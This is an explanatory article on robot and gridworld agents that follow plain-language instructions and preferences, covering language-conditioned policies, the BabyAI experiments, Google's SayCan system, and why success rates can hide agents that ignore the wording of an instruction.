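# Robot and game agents that act on instructions and preferences given in plain language

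## How a sentence can steer an agent, and how a preference differs from a task

A language-guided agent is a robot or computer program that takes a sentence in ordinary language as part of its input and acts on it. It may be a marker in a gridworld (a small simulated board of squares), a character in a video game or a robot arm above a kitchen counter. Older ways of instructing a robot, such as writing control rules or designing a scoring function by hand, require an expert, but almost anyone can say "put the carrot on the plate". *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a survey of robots that handle objects on command, puts this ease of use first among the advantages of language.

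Since 2018 researchers have built many robot and game agents that follow plain-language instructions, and the better ones now complete named tasks most of the time. They do much worse when the instruction also states a preference, meaning a wish about which acceptable result to produce or how to produce it. This is partly because of how the agents turn words into movements, and partly because of how researchers have measured success.

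### From words to movement

Every such agent has a policy, which is a function (usually a neural network) that maps what the agent observes to its next action. If *o* is the observation (say, a camera image), *ℓ* the sentence and *a* the action, a policy without language computes *a* = π(*o*), and a language-conditioned policy computes *a* = π(*o*, *ℓ*). Conditioning means giving the policy this extra input so that the same *o* can lead to a different *a* when *ℓ* changes. The extra input doesn't guarantee this, because a network can choose actions from *o* alone and ignore *ℓ*.

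The function runs repeatedly during a single task. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes this cycle for RT-2, a Google model from 2023. The model received the current camera image and a question containing the request, then output a short string of numbers specifying a target position, angle and opening for the robot's gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new image, and the cycle repeated with the same request, sometimes dozens of times.

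There are two main ways to train a useful policy. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the recorded actions. For RT-2, workers steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations of everyday kitchen tasks. In reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, the agent tries actions and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that lead to more total reward more likely.

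Most recent systems also start from a language model, a network that has learned a good deal about the world by learning to predict text. A vision-language model takes images as well as text. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a vision-language model trained further on robot data to output movements.

A policy trained by imitation learns to use a word only to the extent that the demonstrations change when the word changes. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* that standard robot datasets attach one sentence to a whole episode, even though the robot approaches, grasps and carries an object during it. They hypothesize that the sentence may then work as little more than a label for the task. This would explain why a policy can respond to "carrot" but not to "by the green end".

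### What a preference adds to a task

Suppose someone tells a household robot, "Bring me a piece of fruit from the kitchen," where a bowl holds two apples, a pear and a banana. The robot can satisfy the request with any of the four, by any route, and with any grip that does not crush the fruit. A task instruction defines a set of acceptable courses of action, and a preference ranks the members of that set. "I like pears best" ranks trips that end with a pear above the others, but a trip that ends with an apple still succeeds.

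In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define both ideas mathematically. One is a set of acceptable policies, which can be any non-empty subset of the possible ones. The other is a partial ordering of either policies or trajectories (sequences of states and actions). "Partial" means that some pairs may stay unranked. For example, a person who likes pears best may not care about the route. Abel and colleagues call all of these "tasks", and in their scheme the acceptable set is an ordering with two ranks. So a task and a preference differ in how much detail the speaker supplies.

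Researchers on automated planning made the same distinction before robots ran on neural networks. In *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014), preferences distinguish between plans that achieve the same goals, and the planner looks for the plan with the smallest total penalty for violated preferences. *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey, adds a test for preferences: a user will accept a plan that violates one if there is no other plan.

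That test shows that the wording of the task matters. "Bring me a pear" and "bring me some fruit, a pear if there is one" lead to the same action when the kitchen has pears. When it has none, the agent can't fulfill the first request, but it can still fulfill the second by bringing another fruit.

### Five kinds of preference

A preference for a favourite object is easy to describe. The robot has to recognise the pear and choose it over other objects that would also satisfy the instruction. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tests for robot arms, includes 15 preferences of roughly this sort, among them red objects, sour sauces and canned food.

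An exclusion, such as "not an apple", differs from a favourite in two ways. First, the words do not show how firm it is. If only apples remain, a person who finds them dull will take one, but a person with an allergy will not, so for the second person the exclusion is part of the task. Second, the sentence names the object the robot should avoid. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat exclusions as firm, counting a trial as successful only if the robot completes the task and respects the exclusion. They tested π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, after training it on affirmative instructions only. It succeeded in 92.77% of trials with affirmative instructions and 2.60% of trials with negated ones. A robot that picked among the objects at random should do far better than 2.60%, so the noun probably steered the arm while the "except" before it did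 not. Further training on negated sentences, with no new robot demonstrations, raised the success rate on negated instructions to 88.45%.

A sentence can also tell a robot how to do a task. "Go round the table, hold the banana by the stem, and take your time" specifies the path, grip and speed. The banana ends up in the same place whether or not the robot complies, so a photograph of the final scene cannot show whether it did. Park and colleagues call these how-level instructions.

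A trade-off arises when two wishes conflict, as in "Be quick, but the baby is asleep." One common method turns the sentence into weights for speed and quiet. Suppose the short route scores 1.0 for speed and 0.2 for quiet, and the long route scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on quiet, the short route has the higher total, 0.84 to 0.66. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the long route does, 0.81 to 0.44. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) uses a language model to produce the weights, and includes a similar request to search a house at midnight without waking a child. The prompt requires the largest weight to be much higher than the smallest, which suits an emergency but makes it hard to express a slight preference for quiet.

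The last kind is the standing habit, which the user mentions once and does not intend to repeat. For example, the user may have said weeks ago, "After a run I have a banana." *EgoAsk* (2026) lists related things a household robot would need to know about a particular person, such as who owns an object, where it goes and when it comes out in the daily routine. The user's sentence is missing from *ℓ* when the agent acts, so another part of the system has to store it, notice that the user has just come back from a run, and supply it again. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) does this with a list of plain-language rules that the user can read and edit, each tied to a context such as the room or the lighting. Reaching the goal and avoiding collisions are fixed requirements that no preference can override.

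### Four places where language can enter

A sentence can steer an agent most directly as an input to a trained policy, the *ℓ* in π(*o*, *ℓ*). VLAs work this way, although Yao and colleagues put them in a separate class because a VLA processes words, images and actions in one network. Any of the five kinds of preference can in principle be given through this input, but which ones the policy follows depends on its training data.

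A sentence can also go to a planner that picks from a list of skills, which are short learned behaviours with text labels such as "pick up the pear". SayCan, a Google system from 2022, handles requests for a drink or a snack this way. Preferences for or against an item work well here because they change which skill the planner picks, but instructions about how to do something are mostly lost. If the list has only one skill for picking up the banana, the planner can't pass on "by the stem", even if it interpreted the sentence correctly.

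A third place where a sentence can steer an agent is the reward used in training. A person or a language model translates the sentence into a scoring rule, and reinforcement learning fits a policy to it. The rule is normally a Markov reward, which depends only on the present situation and action, and some preferences cannot be expressed that way. Suppose a robot picks one fruit from each of two bowls, both holding an apple and a pear, for a user who is equally happy with anything except two apples. If the robot keeps no record of its first pick, its total reward is one number for the first bowl plus another for the second. For pear–pear, apple–pear and pear–apple to tie, apple and pear must score the same at each bowl, so apple–apple ties as well. Abel and colleagues prove that such cases exist for acceptable sets and for both sorts of ordering. In this example, a designer could score apples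 slightly lower and accept small differences among the three good outcomes, or let the robot observe its own basket.

Finally, the sentence can go into the prompt of a general-purpose model that was not trained specially for the robot, and the model then writes a plan, a program or the next command. Preferences and past habits can be added to the prompt as more text, though the robot's movements may not reflect all of it precisely. Designers also combine these approaches. In the system that Sethuraman and colleagues built, language models turn the user's remark into weights, which condition a policy that reinforcement learning has already trained to work across many different weightings.

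### Why a high success rate can hide unused words

The usual measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the agent reached the stated goal. This measure does little to show whether the instruction affected the agent's behavior.

Suppose a robot is tested in 100 trials with an apple and a pear on a counter, and is asked for each fruit 50 times. A policy that always reaches for the pear, whatever the sentence, scores 50%. If the tests favor the pear as the training data did, and 90 of the requests are for it, the same policy scores 90%. If the pear is the only fruit on the counter, the policy scores 100%. The same baseline applies to Park and colleagues' tests. With two possible conditions, each assigned to half of the episodes, a policy that ignores the instruction still complies in 50% of its successful episodes.

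Real scenes often resemble the counter with only a pear on it. *HumanoidToolBench (2026)* reports on GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, in a scene where the robot has to pick a tool and break blocks of ice. It succeeded 77% of the time with the proper instruction and 84% of the time with the sentence "The weather is nice today". The robot did not need the instruction because that scene had always been paired with the same task in training. These results don't show what the robot would do if it were asked to do something else in that scene.

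A counterfactual test can show whether a policy uses the sentence. It keeps the scene fixed, changes only the words, and checks whether the behaviour changes as the words require. In the example, the test would run every scene twice, once with each request, and count a success only if both trials come out right. The policy that always takes the pear drops from 50% to 0%, one that picks at random gets 25%, and one that uses the sentence and grasps successfully nine times in ten gets 81%. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) formally state the condition a scene must meet for this test, which is that the robot could feasibly carry out at least two goals and only one of them matches the instruction. They also record which object the robot reached for, to distinguish dropping the right fruit from going to the wrong one.

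A policy can succeed at a task almost every time and still fail when the instruction names a different object. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four policies on a group of simulated tasks where each policy succeeded at least 98% of the time with the original instruction. When they asked for a different object that was visible and within reach, the policies completed the new request in 0% to 11.5% of trials and mostly went for the old object.

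Passing a counterfactual test proves only that a policy's actions depend on the sentence, not that the policy understands it. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) describes a policy that looks up a code for each known sentence instead of reading the instruction as text. On three of the four parts of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, it came within one percentage point of the best published result. Such a policy could tell "apple" from "pear" in a counterfactual test if it had codes for both sentences, but it would have no code for a new sentence. So the changed sentences should include some that training did not cover.

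Preferences make this harder because every acceptable result counts as a success. If the user wanted the banana held by the stem and the robot grabbed it round the middle, the success rate does not change, so the preference has to be measured separately. In LIBERO-PeRM, Li and colleagues give each episode a satisfaction label of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, with 0 for any failed task, and take the average. Without special training, π0.5 completed 97.5% of the tasks that came with a preference about motion and 100% of those with a preference about how to carry out a skill, such as where to grip, but its satisfaction scores were 24.38% and 25.00%. Each score is a quarter of the matching success rate, as it would be if every completed episode had received the label 1/4. The scores therefore do not mean that the robot did as the user wished one time in four.

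For preferences about which object to use, each of the six policies compared had identical success and satisfaction rates (19.12% for π0.5). This suggests that choosing the wrong object already counted as failing the task in this part of the benchmark, so the preference was in effect part of the instruction.

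## BabyAI: learning to follow instructions from scratch in a gridworld

Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU moved simulated blocks in response to typed English commands, using a hand-written grammar. MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers published work on route directions in 2006, and in 2011 Chen and Mooney built a system that learned from observation how to interpret such directions. In 2016, Mei, Bansal and Walter trained a neural network to translate them directly into actions. Researchers then built simulated 3D worlds in which an agent learned words and movement together. In *BabyAI* (2018), Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues point out that in several of these worlds the agent could walk around but not move objects.

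BabyAI, a project at the Montreal research institute Mila, started from the idea that people should be able to teach an agent language directly. The researchers expected users to want to adapt a helper to their own "desires and needs", however good the technology became. Because human teachers are slow and expensive, BabyAI replaces them with a program and uses a small, exactly defined part of English. The agent starts with no knowledge of words, and the researchers count how many lessons it needs.

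### The world and the language

The world is a grid of tiles holding balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. An easy level is a single 6×6 room, and most hard ones are a maze of nine such rooms. The agent sees only a 7×7 block of tiles in the direction it faces, including the tile it stands on, and it can't see through walls or closed doors. It receives three integers for each tile, which give the object's type, its colour and, for doors, whether it is open, closed or locked. So the observation *o* in π(*o*, *ℓ*) is a list of 147 numbers. The action *a* is one of seven: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door) and done.

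The sentences come from a grammar named Baby Language, which has four commands: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, and put one object next to another. Commands describe an object with "a" or "the", an optional colour, a type and an optional location such as "on your left". A group is one command, or two joined by "and". A sentence is one group, or two linked by "then" or "after you".

This gives 2.48 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible instructions from a vocabulary of about thirty words. Two articles, seven colour options (counting none) and five location options (counting none) make 70 descriptions for each type of object, or 280 in all. "Put" takes any of the 210 descriptions that aren't doors, and "next to" takes any of the 280, which makes 58,800 commands. The other three verbs add 560. These 59,360 commands can form about 3.5 billion groups, and pairs of groups joined by either connector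 bring the total to 2.48 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

In the instruction "put a red ball next to the grey box after you open the door", "after you" separates two tasks and tells the agent to do the second one first. "Open" takes one object description, "the door", which doesn't specify a colour or location. "Put next to" takes two, "a red ball" and "the grey box". A program called the verifier tracks which objects in the grid match each description and what the agent does. It reports success once the agent has opened a matching door and then placed any red ball beside a grey box.

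The instruction may also leave out necessary steps. If the door is locked, the agent has to work out that it needs a key of the same colour, and perhaps that it must first move a box out of the way.

### Nineteen levels, an artificial teacher and a network

BabyAI has 19 levels, which draw on 13 abilities such as ignoring irrelevant objects, finding a way through a maze or understanding "pick up". The last level, BossLevel, requires all 13. Four of the levels require no language. In GoToObj, for example, the room contains only one object, so the agent can score 100% without using the instruction. GoToLocal is the easiest level that requires language, since the room contains several objects and the instruction names one of them.

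The teacher is a hand-written program called the bot. It receives each instruction already parsed and keeps a stack of subgoals. If it has to open a yellow door and finds it locked, it adds getting the yellow key to the top of the stack, perhaps adds exploring on top of that, and then works back down. It uses only what it has seen so far and searches for the shortest path to each target.

The bot can demonstrate every level, but it does each task in only one way. Nothing in Baby Language makes it take a longer route or approach a box from the other side. A network that learns by copying the bot therefore gets no examples of instructions about how to do a task, and the same gap appears in data from real robots.

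The network reads the sentence word by word with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which condenses it into a vector. A convolutional network, which detects local patterns in a grid, processes the 7×7 view. The sentence affects this processing through FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) layers, which replace the strength *x* of each visual feature with γ*x* + β, where the network computes γ and β from the sentence vector. For "go to the red ball", training can produce a large γ for features that respond to red and a γ near zero for features that respond to blue. A long short-term memory (LSTM) carries information from one step to the next, since most of a maze is out of view at any moment.

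### What the lessons cost

Trained by imitation learning on a million demonstrations per level, the larger version of this network reached success rates between 99.2% and 100% on the single-room levels. It did worse on long, compound instructions, with success rates of 87.7% on SynthSeq, which has sequences of commands, and 77% on BossLevel, where the average demonstration takes 84 steps.

A million demonstrations seems far too many for a task as simple as walking to a red ball, so Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues also estimated the smallest number that would bring the agent to 99% success, their threshold for solving a level. For reinforcement learning, they estimated the smallest number of trial-and-error episodes needed to reach the same threshold.

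| Level | What the agent has to do | Demonstrations needed | Reinforcement learning episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | Reach the red ball among grey boxes | 8,400–12,400 | 15,900–17,400 |
| GoToRedBall | Reach the red ball among mixed objects | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| GoToLocal | Reach the object named in the sentence | 149,000–193,000 | 0.9–1.1 million |
| PickupLoc | Pick up an object, sometimes identified by location | 204,000–241,000 | 1.4–1.6 million |
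| PutNextLocal | Put one named object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2.2–2.7 million |
| GoTo | Reach a named object in a maze | 341,000–409,000 | 0.8–2.0 million |

The difference between GoToRedBall and GoToLocal comes close to isolating how many extra demonstrations the agent needs to learn language. The room is the same size, the irrelevant objects are of the same kinds, and demonstrations average about five steps in both. The only new requirement in GoToLocal is to use the sentence to pick the target. Learning to do so means connecting a few nouns and six colours to what the agent sees, and it roughly triples the number of demonstrations needed, adding something like 100,000.

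Training on an easier level first helped if that level involved language. After training on GoToLocal, the agent needed 71,000 to 89,000 demonstrations to learn PickupLoc, about a third of the usual number, and 183,000 to 216,000 to learn GoTo, about half the usual number. Training first on GoToObjMaze, where the maze has only one object and the agent can ignore the instruction, raised the number for GoTo to between 444,000 and 602,000. Perhaps the agent had learned to head for the first object it saw and then had to unlearn this.

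A teacher can also choose demonstrations to suit the agent. In the interactive experiment, the agent began with 1,024 demonstrations. In each round, the bot demonstrated missions that the agent had just failed, enlarging the training set by about a fifth, and a new agent then trained on the larger set. This cut the number of demonstrations needed to under 2,000 for GoToRedBallGrey and about 100,000 for GoToLocal. Changing the teacher also reduced the number. GoToLocal took about 78,000 demonstrations when they came from an agent that had learned the level by reinforcement learning, which the researchers attributed to the teacher and learner having the same architecture.

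The BabyAI paper concluded that teaching by real people would require data efficiency to improve by at least a factor of a thousand. If a person takes ten seconds to demonstrate one GoToLocal mission, 170,000 demonstrations take about 470 hours. A thousandfold improvement would reduce that to just under half an hour.

*BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) reduced the number of demonstrations needed, though by far less than a thousandfold, with three small changes to the network. It removed a pooling step that discarded detail early in the visual processing, added shortcut connections around the FiLM layers, and replaced the three integers for each tile with learned vectors. With the same million demonstrations, success on BossLevel rose from 77% to 90.4%. On GoToLocal, the new network reached 99.8% with 50,000 demonstrations, while the old one reached 97.8% with 100,000.

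Success fell on one level, GoToImpUnlock, from 87.2% to 84.0%. In this level, the instruction doesn't mention that a door is locked. Each level had one training run, so the drop may be due to chance.

### Wishes that don't fit the grammar

Every sentence in Baby Language states a goal that a program can check. The language has no "not", "or", "if" or "nearest", and no adverbs of manner. A user who prefers the left-hand door can say "open the red door on your left", but this makes the left-hand door a requirement. The grammar cannot express "open a red door, the left one if possible", "any door but the red one" or "go round the edge of the room".

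This was a reasonable choice for an experiment on how much training an agent needs. The experiment required millions of episodes, each with an unambiguous score, and a program can't score an instruction like "take your time" until someone defines how slowly the agent must act.

One preference is nevertheless built in. In the reinforcement learning experiments an agent that fails gets a reward of 0, and an agent that succeeds gets

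1 − 0.9 × *n* / *n*<sub>max</sub>

where *n* is the number of steps it took and *n*<sub>max</sub> is the step limit for the mission. Suppose the limit is 100, the instruction is "go to a red door", and there are two red doors, one 20 steps away and the other 50. Going to the near door earns 1 − 0.9 × 20/100 = 0.82. Going to the far door earns 0.55. The verifier accepts both, but training pushes the agent towards the near one. The learning algorithm also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, which adds to the pressure for short episodes.

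Suppose the near door leads to a room where someone is asleep, and the user would rather the agent went to the far one. If the two doors differ in their position relative to the agent, the user may be able to specify the far door by its location. But the user can't tell the agent to give speed less weight. The 0.9 is a constant in the formula, and the wording of an instruction affects the reward only because longer instructions come with a higher step limit. To change the weight on speed, someone would have to rewrite the reward and train the agent again. The same formula appears in *PriorZero* (2026), which trains a single agent on 18 BabyAI levels.

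Imitation learning doesn't use this reward, but the bot's search for shortest paths brings a similar preference for speed into the demonstrations.

### BabyAI and pretrained language models

Learning words from scratch takes so much training that the obvious alternative is to start with a network already trained on a lot of text. SayCan used such a network as a planner. In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, Li, Puig and colleagues (2022) used one as the policy itself. They took GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and gave it the instruction, the agent's past actions and the 7×7 view written out in phrases such as "purple ball" and "grey wall". They then used imitation learning to train GPT-2 and a small added output network to predict the next action.

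The GPT-2 policy's advantage over the original BabyAI network was largest on PutNextLocal with 500 demonstrations, where it succeeded 93.0% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the BabyAI network. With 100 demonstrations both did badly (11.1% and 14.3%), and with 10,000 both did well (99.9% and 97.7%).

These figures don't show that the thousandfold improvement is close, because they can't be reliably compared with the hundreds of thousands of demonstrations in the 2018 estimates. Even the baselines differ between papers. With 5,000 demonstrations on GoToLocal, Li and colleagues report that the original network reached 99.9%, whereas Hui and colleagues report 72.5%. The two groups must have trained or counted differently, so only comparisons within one set of experiments are safe. Within the GPT-2 experiments, the advantage on GoToLocal with 1,000 demonstrations was only 0.4 percentage points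 (99.0% against 98.6%).

It is also doubtful that GPT-2 helped because it had learned what the words meant. In VirtualHome, a simulated household, Li and colleagues replaced every word with a random other one, so that an instruction to put a fork on a table became gibberish. After 20,000 demonstrations, the policy succeeded on new combinations of goals 58.8% of the time with the gibberish and 58.2% with the real words. When they trained the same network from scratch, success fell to 47.0%. Pretraining therefore helped mostly by preparing the network to handle sequences of symbols, and the demonstrations still had to teach it what each symbol required. A word that the demonstrations never contain, such as "preferably", would probably do little to steer this kind of policy, however often it appeared in GPT-2's training text.

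Later researchers dropped the demonstrations. In *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) combined six games into a test for general-purpose language models, and expected BabyAI to be relatively easy. The models have no special training for the game. Each gets a prompt with the mission and the available actions, then short descriptions of the scene such as "a blue box 3 steps right", and replies with an action. Across five kinds of mission, GPT-4o completed 77.6%, Llama 3.1 70B 73.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68.0%. Adding an image of the grid raised Claude's score to 82% and lowered GPT-4o's to 62%. The models had particular trouble placing one object next to another.

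BALROG scores each BabyAI episode as either 0 or 100, which removes the reward for finishing quickly. A user's preference for the far door would not affect the score either.

Some failures had more to do with the set-up than with language. *BALROG*'s prompt describes "pick up" as taking "the object below you", which *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) points out fits BabyAI only loosely. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. With BALROG's standard agent, it completed none of the missions that involve putting one object next to another. They then split the work between two prompts, one for describing the scene and one for choosing the action, and had a language model revise both based on failed episodes. The success rate on these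 missions rose to as much as 72.5%, with no change to the model's weights.

By August 2026 a small model could do most of BALROG's BabyAI missions without any such help. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, found that GPT-5.4-mini, alternating between written reasoning and actions, had already reached the ceiling on four of the five kinds of mission. On the fifth, picking up one object and then going to another, it succeeded about 67% of the time. They then let a coding agent study the records of 200 practice episodes and write reusable functions for the model to call. This brought the success rate close to 100% and cut the text the model produced per episode to about an eighth. These missions take only about ten moves, far fewer than those in BossLevel, and the model receives its surroundings as text. Even so, a general-purpose model can now follow, without demonstrations,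 the sort of instruction that the 2018 network needed hundreds of thousands of demonstrations to learn.

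## SayCan: a language model chooses among a robot's skills

BabyAI's network had to learn words and movements from the same lessons. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) at Google and Everyday Robots split this work between separate networks. They connected a language model to a mobile robot, made by Everyday Robots, in an office kitchen. The language model reads the request and chooses from a fixed list of skills, and policies trained on robot data carry out the chosen skill. In the system's name, SayCan, "say" refers to the language model and "can" to an estimate of the robot's abilities.

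The second part is necessary because a language model on its own plans kitchen tasks poorly. If it is told about a spilled drink, it may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, even if the kitchen has none and the robot couldn't operate one.

### The loop

The robot has wheels, a camera, and an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. Its kitchen contains 15 everyday objects, such as a sponge, an apple and a can of Red Bull, and five named locations: two counters, a table, a bin and the user's position. Its skills have labels such as "find a sponge", "pick up the sponge", "go to the table" and "put down the sponge".

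Suppose the user says, "I spilled my coke, can you bring me something to clean it up?" SayCan puts this sentence after a prompt of 17 worked examples, each with a request and a numbered plan, and leaves the first line of the new plan blank. It uses the language model only to compute the probability that each label on the list comes next, whereas a chatbot would fill the blank with any likely text. The plan can't include a vacuum cleaner because no label mentions one.

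Each skill also has an affordance, an estimate of how likely it is to succeed if the robot starts it now. SayCan multiplies this estimate by the language model's score for the skill, and the robot runs the skill with the highest product. SayCan then adds that skill's label to the plan and repeats the calculation with a new camera image, until the label with the highest product is "done".

Suppose that in the first round the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. No sponge is in view, so the affordance of picking one up is 0.05, while the affordance of finding one is 0.95. Multiplying the scores by the affordances gives 0.025 and 0.285, so the robot goes to look for a sponge. In later rounds it picks up the sponge, brings it to the user and stops. Ahn and colleagues show a real case in which the affordances overrode the language model's first choice.

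In a text-only simulation of 50 requests, the planner produced a correct plan ending in "done" 88% of the time with all 17 worked examples and 10% of the time with none. Much of the difference came from whether the planner ended its plans correctly. With no examples, it got 52% right when it didn't have to finish with "done".

### Why the two scores are multiplied

SayCan tries to pick the skill most likely to bring the request closer to completion. In principle a skill could make progress whether it succeeds or fails, so

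P(progress) = P(success) × P(progress if it succeeds) + P(failure) × P(progress if it fails).

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the second term. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with a probability equal to the language model's score for its label. Writing *ℓ* for the user's sentence, *k* for the label and *s* for the present state of the robot and kitchen, this leaves

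P(progress) ∝ P(success | *s*, *k*) × P(*k* | *ℓ*).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", which is enough for ranking the skills.

The assumption about successful skills is the less reliable one. P(*k* | *ℓ*) is the probability that the words of a skill's label come next, so it depends on phrasing as well as usefulness. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelled label, or one with "a" where "an" belongs, could disrupt the scoring.

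In this formula, the language model's score doesn't depend on the camera image, and the affordance doesn't depend on the user's sentence. Suppose the user asks for the riper of two pears. The language model receives the word "riper" but no image, and the value function receives the image with only the label "pick up the pear", so neither score reflects which pear the user wants.

### How SayCan sets the affordances

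For picking things up, the affordance comes from a value function, a network trained by reinforcement learning to predict future reward. The reward is 1 if the robot completes the skill and 0 if it doesn't, so the prediction is roughly the probability of success. Another network moves the arm, because it succeeded more often than the policy trained by reinforcement learning. It was trained by imitation on 68,000 demonstrations and 12,000 successful autonomous attempts. The value function therefore predicts the success of a somewhat different policy from the one the robot uses.

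Other skills use simpler rules.

| Type of skill | Affordance |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object | The value function's output, rescaled so that 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.5 becomes 1 |
| Find an object or go to a location | Falls with distance, from 1 at 0 metres to 0 at 100 metres |
| Put down an object | Always 1 |
| Done | Always 0.1 |

The published formula for the distance rule has the same difference in its numerator and denominator, so it would always give 1. Ahn and colleagues presumably intended a value that falls with distance. Even with that correction, the rule has little effect in a kitchen, since an object 3 metres away gets 0.97 and one 10 metres away gets 0.90.

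### 101 requests in two kitchens

The first version of SayCan, from April 2022, used a Google language model called FLAN. In August the team switched to PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, according to *Google AI integrates PaLM with robotics SayCan update* (2022), a forum post quoting the project's website. Ahn and colleagues tested both versions on the same 101 requests in a mock kitchen, where the robots had also trained. Three people judged whether each plan would achieve the request and whether the robot then achieved it. Each counted as a success if at least two of the three said yes.

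With PaLM, SayCan planned 84% of the requests correctly and executed 74%. In a real office kitchen, it planned 81% correctly and executed 60%, so most of the drop in execution came from the physical skills.

The requests fall into seven families. The table gives the mock-kitchen results.

| Family | Requests | Example | PaLM: planned / executed | FLAN: planned / executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | Let go of the coke can | 100% / 100% | 67% / 67% |
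| Nouns | 15 | Bring me a fruit | 67% / 47% | 60% / 53% |
| Verbs | 15 | Restock the rice chips on the far counter | 100% / 93% | 80% / 67% |
| Structured | 15 | Move the rice chips to the far counter | 93% / 87% | 100% / 87% |
| Embodiment | 11 | Put down the can, starting with it already in hand | 64% / 55% | 64% / 55% |
| Crowd-sourced | 15 | Red Bull is my favourite drink, may I have one? | 87% / 87% | 73% / 67% |
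| Long-horizon | 15 | Throw away the spilled coke, then bring something to clean with | 73% / 47% | 47% / 33% |
| All | 101 | | 84% / 74% | 70% / 61% |

In a family of 15 requests, each one accounts for almost seven percentage points, so small differences mean little. PaLM clearly helped with single skills and long plans. With FLAN, most failures on long requests came from stopping early, for example after bringing one of two objects.

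The larger model helped much less with the noun family, where correct plans rose from nine to ten and successful executions fell from eight to seven. Requests in this family describe an object, and the planner has to work out which one fits. Choosing a favourite or obeying an exclusion requires the same ability, so the family most similar to preference requests was among those that improved least.

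Ahn and colleagues also removed each half of the system in turn. Removing the affordances cut the share of requests that PaLM planned correctly from 84% to 67%. The largest drop, from 64% to 18%, was in the embodiment family, where requests depend on the robot's starting situation. With FLAN, the weaker language model, the overall planning rate fell from 70% to 38%. The affordances may have helped PaLM less because it made fewer mistakes in ordering the steps.

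When the researchers removed the language model and gave the user's request directly to the low-level policy, the policy succeeded 0% of the time, even on requests for a single skill. It had learned from a fixed set of commands and couldn't handle other wording. Replacing each request with the most similar known command raised success on single-skill requests to 60%, but every other family of requests stayed at 0%.

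### Requests that contained a preference

Some of the crowd-sourced requests mention what the user likes, such as "My favorite drink is redbull, bring one to me." The FLAN version planned and executed a close variant of this request in both kitchens. This is weak evidence that the system acts on preferences, because the user also asks for the drink. A planner that ignored "favorite" and matched the word "redbull" would do equally well.

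The instruction "I like fruits, can you bring me something I'd like?" is a better test because the request is vague and only the first clause narrows it down. The FLAN version also succeeded at this, in its one trial.

A user may also imply a preference without stating it. In a published video, someone asked for a drink and a snack to recover from a workout, and the robot brought water and an apple, which seems a better choice than soda and chips. But the FLAN results list the same request as a planning failure. The video shows that the system can infer such a preference, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

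SayCan had more trouble with exclusions and indirect descriptions. Ahn and colleagues report failures on requests such as a snack that isn't an apple, or a drink with caffeine. Two requests in the FLAN results differ almost only in the negation: "Bring me a fruit from the close counter" succeeded, and "bring me something that is not a fruit from the close counter" failed. With one trial of each, chance could explain the difference, especially since a plain request for a bag of chips from the same counter also failed. Still, the pattern fits the results for π0.5, which mostly failed when a sentence named the object to avoid.

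The programmer's worked examples in the prompt can also bias the robot's choices. If too many of them involve apples, the scores for apples become distorted, so a user who asks for "a snack" may get something the examples favoured.

The researchers partly fixed the problem with exclusions by having the language model write an explanation before scoring the labels. The explanation restates the request and names what the robot will do, and SayCan then scores the labels with this text in the prompt. This probably helps because the prompt now names a particular drink, so the model no longer has to work out which drinks have caffeine or what "isn't" rules out when it scores the labels.

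The evidence for this remedy is three selected successes, with no success rate. The prompt also contained a worked example about bringing "something that isn't a fruit". These cases show that the method can work on requests close to its examples, but not how often it works or how well it would handle a different kind of exclusion.

### Wishes about manner stop at the label

In SayCan, the policy that moves the arm receives only the camera image, *o*, and the label of the chosen skill, *k*, so the robot's action is π(*o*, *k*) instead of π(*o*, *ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the user's instruction. If the list of skills has only one label for picking up a banana, the policy doesn't receive a preference such as "hold the banana by the stem".

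A better language model can't fix this. Sending the whole sentence to the low-level policy doesn't help either, since that approach succeeded 0% of the time.

Someone could add more labels, such as "pick up the banana by the stem", but each new label needs its own skill. The team had trained 551 skills, using demonstrations that took ten robots eleven months to collect. With three grips and two speeds for each, the total would be 3,306. *Code as Policies*, another Google system from 2022, avoids a list of labelled skills by having the language model write a short program, which can include numbers such as a speed or a distance.

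The planner can follow some preferences about how to do a task using only the skills on its list. If the user wants the can in the bin before the robot fetches the sponge, the planner can put those skills in that order. It can also follow a preference about where to put something down, if the place is one of the named locations.

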